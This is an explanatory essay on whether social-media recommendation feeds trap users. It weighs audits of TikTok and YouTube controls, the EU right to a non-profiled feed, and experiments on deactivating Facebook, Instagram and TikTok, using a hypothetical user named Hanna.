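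Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity material, because the software's predictions would have been least certain for them. The estimates followed this pattern, but the differences between groups were too small to rule out chance. Alternatively, people who stay up later may watch different things at three in the morning, which would change the mix in their feeds even if the software's predictions about their tastes stayed the same.

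Still, in almost every category, people became more likely to watch the videos the app recommended, as they would if the software had become better at choosing for them. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the boost did not affect, stayed the same. That counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people like the app more.

If one video can change a feed for weeks, the feed can hardly be fixed by past choices. But the platform chose the video. Hanna could not have asked for it if she didn't know what she was missing, and the people who received it went to bed later.

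### How much of a real feed follows the past

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how closely real feeds follow past behaviour, using the first thousand videos in the donated viewing histories of 220 TikTok users. A video counted as following past behaviour if, for example, it had the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or shared a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end.

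Slightly more than half of the videos met one of these conditions. Some matches are coincidences, because many unrelated videos use the same hashtags. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still matched. They concluded that 30% to 50% of the videos followed the user's interests. If 50% of videos matched, and a fifth of those that didn't follow the user's interests matched by chance, then about 38% did follow them.

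The share averaged 74% for the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds and 31% for the quarter with the least. The first group liked 14% of the videos they saw and the second 3%. Vombatkere and colleagues name likes and follows as the main drivers of personalisation. They may be right, but their method would produce some of the link between likes and personalisation anyway, because someone who likes more videos gives later ones more chances to match something they liked.

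After the first hundred videos, the average share stayed fairly steady, which is some evidence that the feed does not keep narrowing. But a thousand videos is only about eleven days of viewing at the median of about 90 a day cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025). *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which repeated earlier tests with automated accounts, found that accounts that liked videos were initially shown a wider range of material, and that the feed began to follow their past behaviour closely only after about a thousand videos. The donated histories might therefore stop just as the narrowing starts.

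Automated accounts let researchers control the history that a feed learns from. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 of them through American servers for about an hour a day. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched their assigned interests and skipped the rest after a second or two. A language model decided which videos matched.

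Of these accounts, 32 resembled the two-topic example. Each played 25 cooking videos and then 25 videos about flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or American politics. Videos on the account's two topics soon made up about 70% of its feed, but nearly all of them were about cooking. Three days later, each account played another 25 videos on its non-cooking topic, which made little difference to the feed.

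Early luck cannot explain this, because cooking came out ahead whatever the other topic was. Cooking may have had an advantage because the accounts always watched the cooking videos first and liked every one they saw, but liked videos on the other topic only if they took the side the researchers had assigned. TikTok may also hold back some divisive material, or have more good cooking videos to offer.

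Another 32 accounts, eight for each divisive topic, started with only that topic but still liked any cooking videos they came across. The number of videos they received over 15 days varied greatly.

| Starting topic | Videos on that topic, all eight accounts together |
|---|---|
| American politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theories | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

All of these accounts started with 25 videos, so something besides past behaviour affected what they were shown. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity is the whole explanation, because hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about American politics.

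Even the most focused feeds seemed to contain at most about 80% matching videos. For the accounts that started with politics, the share fell to about 20% towards the end of the third and sixth days before recovering, possibly because the software was testing other topics. Hanna's feed would probably follow her interests less closely, because the accounts liked and bookmarked every matching video, whereas even the donors with the most personalised feeds liked only about one video in seven.

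None of the accounts stopped watching cooking videos, so the audit cannot show how long TikTok keeps recommending them to someone who loses interest. Researchers could test this by having the accounts skip every cooking video from the eighth day and counting the days until cooking no longer filled the feed.

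## Whether users can change their feed or leave

If Hanna could clear the cooking videos from her feed by skipping them for a few evenings, her past choices would be a nuisance but hardly a trap. If nothing she did made any difference, she really would be stuck. There is a lot of room in between, and critics who say that feeds trap people seldom say how badly. Suppose Hanna wants to get rid of the cooking videos, or of the whole app. Her position could be any of these, roughly from worst to best:

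- There is no way out. Whatever she clicks or skips, the cooking videos keep coming.
- There is a way out, but she doesn't know about it.
- She knows about a button that should help, but pressing it does little.
- There is a way out that works, but it costs too much. Deleting the app might cut her off from her friends, for example.
- There is a way out that works, she knows about it and can afford it, and she doesn't take it.

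The last case is the hardest to interpret. Hanna may be happy with her feed, or she may intend every night to change it and never do so. Records of which buttons people press look the same either way.

### What a user could ever be shown

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, found a way to test whether users can change their recommendations at all. They call an item reachable if a user could bring it into their recommendations by revising old ratings or rating new items the software suggests. The share of unseen items that a user can reach measures how much control the user has.

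A made-up recommender shows how an item can be impossible to recommend to any user, whatever their tastes. It scores each film for comedy and horror, multiplies each score by the user's taste for that genre, adds the results and recommends the film with the highest total.

| Film | Comedy, horror | Likes both (1, 1) | Likes only comedy (2, 0) | Dislikes both (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farce | 4, 0 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
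| Slasher | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Nature documentary | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vampire comedy | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The vampire comedy never ranks first, even for someone who likes both comedy and horror. Its total is always a weighted average of the other three films' totals, so at least one of them does as well or better. A person who would love it could rate films for years without the software ever recommending it. If the software recommended two films instead of one, the vampire comedy would appear second for the person who likes only comedy.

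Dean and colleagues tested models trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. When a model described each film with only 16 numbers, they found that about 60% of the films were reachable for users who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% were reachable. Their method can miss reachable films, so the true figures may be higher. The films it classed as unreachable tended to have fewer and lower ratings.

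Control also depended on what users could change. People who could revise all their old ratings had more control if they had rated many films, especially in the complex models. People who could only rate five new suggestions had more control in the simple models, and slightly less if they had already rated many films. Video feeds are more like the second case, because users mostly react to whatever comes next. Rating five random films gave people slightly more control than rating the five the software expected them to like.

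Reachability concerns only what is possible, so a film counts as reachable even if Hanna would have to give five stars to fifty films she hated. Dean and colleagues also propose a measure of that difficulty. Their models stayed fixed during the test, whereas a video feed keeps taking in new videos and data. Outsiders can't inspect TikTok's or YouTube's models in this way, so they have tested the controls users have.

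### YouTube's buttons

In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a study of YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers (Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*). The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four standard signals or, in a control group, no signal (Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*). The researchers assigned volunteers to groups at random, then checked how often YouTube recommended videos too similar to ones the volunteer had rejected.

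Choosing "Don't recommend channel" on YouTube prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, meaning those too similar to a video the user had rejected, and removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. A dislike prevented only 12% and "Not interested" only 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. In the control group, about 2.3% of later recommendations were too similar to any given rejected video. If the same percentages apply, "Don't recommend channel" would cut the unwanted videos from 23 in every thousand recommendations to about 13, and "Not interested" would cut them to about 20.

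Yet in an August 2022 audit, "Not interested" worked very well on YouTube's homepage. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had automated accounts watch 40 videos on one topic, such as criticism of religion or right-wing politics, and then make 40 attempts to get rid of it. Accounts that pressed "Not interested" whenever the topic appeared on their homepage cut its share there by 88% on average. Accounts that deleted the videos from their watch history cut it by 77%. On accounts that only refreshed the page, the topic's share rose by 32%. None of the methods significantly changed the suggestions beside a video being watched.

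Both results may be right, because people and automated accounts used the button differently. The automated accounts pressed it repeatedly and stopped watching the topic. Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos as they chose and may have kept watching similar ones. Mozilla also counted the suggestions beside videos, where both studies found the controls less effective. The button therefore seems to work for someone who keeps pressing it, but to do little for someone who presses it once and doesn't change what they watch.

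Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults and estimated that 44% of those who use YouTube didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Among people who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to try to stop them. Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, but only about a third knew about "Don't recommend channel", the most effective option in Mozilla's study.

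Low use therefore doesn't show that people are content. Mozilla's volunteers gave feedback about 80 times per thousand videos when they could see the extra button and 37 times when they couldn't, although the difference was statistically clear only among people who gave little feedback. Use of tools for limiting time is also low. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), which draws on internal Meta and TikTok data that came out in American lawsuits, reports that often fewer than 2% of minors used tools such as screen-time limits, break reminders and parental controls.

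YouTube users can also turn off their watch history, which can leave the homepage with no recommendations. No published experiment seems to have measured how this affects what people watch or for how long. The closest evidence comes from the accounts that deleted their history, and deletion did not always fully reset their recommendations. The share of videos criticising religion, for example, fell only from 32% to 24%.

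### Skipping, rejecting and relapsing on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, came close to answering how long TikTok keeps recommending cooking to someone who has lost interest. They trained automated accounts on an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing record to several new accounts that differed only in what they did next.

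In a first test with cooking, each account went through another 200 videos, about as many as a typical user sees in a little over two days. Cooking then made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped everything, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each cooking video "Not interested". That last figure is about what an account with no history would see. This test suggests Hanna could get rid of most of her cooking videos in a little over two days by marking each one "Not interested".

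Kaplan and colleagues then ran the comparison five times for each topic. Both methods reduced the unwanted videos, and "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs. But TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, where many users may never find it.

The European Commission's preliminary view is that this button is ineffective, but the audit suggests that it works, at least for accounts that use it on every video. Kaplan and colleagues do not think their results discredit users who say it failed them, since a real reduction can still fall well short of what someone expected. People are also less persistent than the audit's software and have more than one interest. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated earlier audits and found that their results go out of date quickly.

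In the last part of the experiment, some accounts resumed watching the topic they had been avoiding. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if one of these accounts then received significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept avoiding it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
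| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

If Hanna takes up cooking again, she will want the recipes back, so a feed that brings them back seems to be working as it should. But if someone trying to give up betting watches a few clips on a bad evening, their feed could fill with betting again. A more responsive feed would make it easier to leave an old interest but also easier to fall back into it, so it would not suit everyone. A person who is quitting something needs a setting that stays in place when they lapse.

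TikTok and Instagram also let users reset their recommendations. No one seems to have published a test of these resets, but the new accounts in this audit suggest that the effect might not last long. After an account had watched 25 cooking videos from a search, it watched every cooking video that appeared in its feed, and cooking made up 45% of the first 200 videos it received there. If Hanna reset her feed and then behaved as before, it could fill up with cooking again within days. A reset should help her more if her tastes have changed, because her recommendations would no longer reflect years of watching cooking videos.

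### The European right to a feed without profiling

Platforms with more than 45 million users in the European Union must let people there choose a feed that is not personalised (European Commission, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). This might be a chronological feed or one that shows whatever is popular. In experiments, people have generally spent less time on feeds like these.

Meta let users choose a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, but the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever the user closed them, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal news service. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court. In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered the company to make the choice permanent for users in the Netherlands or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta changed its Dutch apps in January 2026 while it appealed, according to DSA Observatory's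 *Ineffective by design* (2026). The appeal court then raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*.

Before the change, switching to the chronological feed took little effort, but users had to do it every time they opened the app. If Hanna opened Instagram ten times a day, she had to choose the chronological feed ten times, including at midnight, when she was least likely to bother. A permanent setting lets her choose once, at breakfast. It is a weak commitment device because she can still switch back.

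Official audits don't reliably show whether such settings help people. YouTube's auditors reported checking that the settings changed the recommendations. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of these audits, argues that the audits overlook how people experience the settings, including whether users understand them and notice any difference.

Figures on how many Europeans use the non-personalised feeds do not seem to be public. In a 2023 sample of active X users in the United States, 24% said they used the chronological feed, which had its own tab, even though the personalised feed was the default. So a substantial minority will leave a personalised feed when the alternative is easy to find. The other 76% may have preferred the default, or never given it much thought.

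### What remains after the algorithm is off

That figure comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment run without X's help. The researchers randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Because the assignment was random, some people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and some who had been using the algorithmic feed switched it off.

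Entertainment accounts supplied 52% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 42% in the chronological one, while news outlets supplied 11% and 27%. Users could therefore get less entertainment and more news by switching to the chronological tab.

Switching the algorithm on increased people's engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure. It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no detectable effect on those views, and the fall in engagement was small enough to be due to chance. Neither switch significantly affected people's well-being.

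Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users who saw these posts began to follow the activists. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Posts by those accounts would still appear in a user's chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

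The experiment can't quite show that switching the algorithm off fails to undo the effects of switching it on, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off were a different group, who had been using the default feed for an unknown length of time. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm, perhaps because they care more about control. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and similar characteristics did not explain the result, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences might.

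The explanation is still plausible, and it applies beyond politics. Suppose Hanna followed forty cooks because the algorithm kept suggesting them. If she switches to a feed of only the accounts she follows, she will still see cooking every day, even though the algorithm no longer chooses her posts. To stop seeing it, she would also have to unfollow the cooks. A better test would switch the algorithm on for some users, later switch it off for all of them, and help a random half unfollow the accounts they had added while it was on.

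### Leaving alone

Deleting an app cuts users off from the accounts they follow as well as from the feed. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues tested the effects of leaving Facebook for four weeks. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, they found users willing to deactivate their accounts for that long for less than $102, and paid a random group of them to do it.

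Deactivating freed about an hour a day. People reported using other social media less as well, and spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. In the experiment on time limits, by contrast, much of the saved time went to other apps. Deactivating also raised well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

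A larger experiment in 2020 found smaller effects. People who deactivated Facebook for the six weeks before the presidential election reported an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations in happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who deactivated it for only one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04.

These people were able to leave for at least some weeks when paid, which counts against the idea that most users are unable to stop. But the 2018 experiment excluded anyone who wanted $102 or more to leave, and that group may have included the people who would have found it hardest to stay away. The gains in well-being were also too small to suggest that these apps make a typical user miserable.

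### Wanting everyone to leave

People can also be stuck on an app even if they use it exactly as much as they intend to. In Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), more than 1,000 American college students put a price on going four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. They priced leaving alone, leaving when other students at their university had also been asked to leave, and having every participating student leave together.

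| Average price for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| To leave when others had been asked to | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| For everyone to leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user therefore wanted money to leave alone but would have paid for everyone to leave. To see how both can make sense, set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero. Using TikTok while everyone else does is then worth −$24. Leaving alone would make the student another $55 worse off, so being the only one without TikTok must be worth −$79:

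price of leaving alone = value of using − value of being left out

$55 = −$24 − (−$79)

Suppose a student, Hanna, watches her feed for twenty minutes a day, as she planned, and never regrets it. She could delete the app tonight without a struggle, but she would miss the jokes, invitations and gossip, so she would be right to stay. All her friends might be in the same position, each staying because the others do. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone makes the sensible choice but ends up worse off than if they had all chosen differently.

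A time limit would not help Hanna here, because she has no trouble controlling herself. She needs her friends to leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies may also gain by making it unpleasant to be left out, since this can keep people on an app without improving it.

When the researchers asked users who wished an app gone why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users gave this as their main reason. Fewer mentioned addiction.

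There are several reasons to be careful with the prices. The joint deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, so students may have offered to pay for it to express disapproval, without expecting to have to pay. But participants in the Instagram study thought, on average, that it had about a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more. About half of the people who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study. All the participants were students, who may depend on these apps more than Hanna does.

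The number of people in the trap is also uncertain. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone on campus to leave the app for a month, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay and 57% would prefer a world without the app. The two questions are different, but the answers would probably be closer if people had settled views. Only 5% wanted a world without map apps, so the students were not hostile to phone apps in general.

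The results also seem at odds with the deactivation experiments, in which people who left while most of their friends stayed became slightly happier. People who leave alone may lose out in ways that mood surveys don't measure, such as not hearing about a party. Or, as Bursztyn and colleagues allow, people may expect to miss more than they do. The 2018 experiment gives this second explanation some support, because people valued Facebook less after four weeks without it. If the explanation is right, a month away could show some people that they miss less than they feared.

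Closing these apps for everyone would free the students who want that, but the rest would lose something. About 40% of the TikTok users and 54% of the Instagram users would not have paid anything for everyone to leave together. Friends who agree to leave together can get some of the same benefit without deciding for anyone else.
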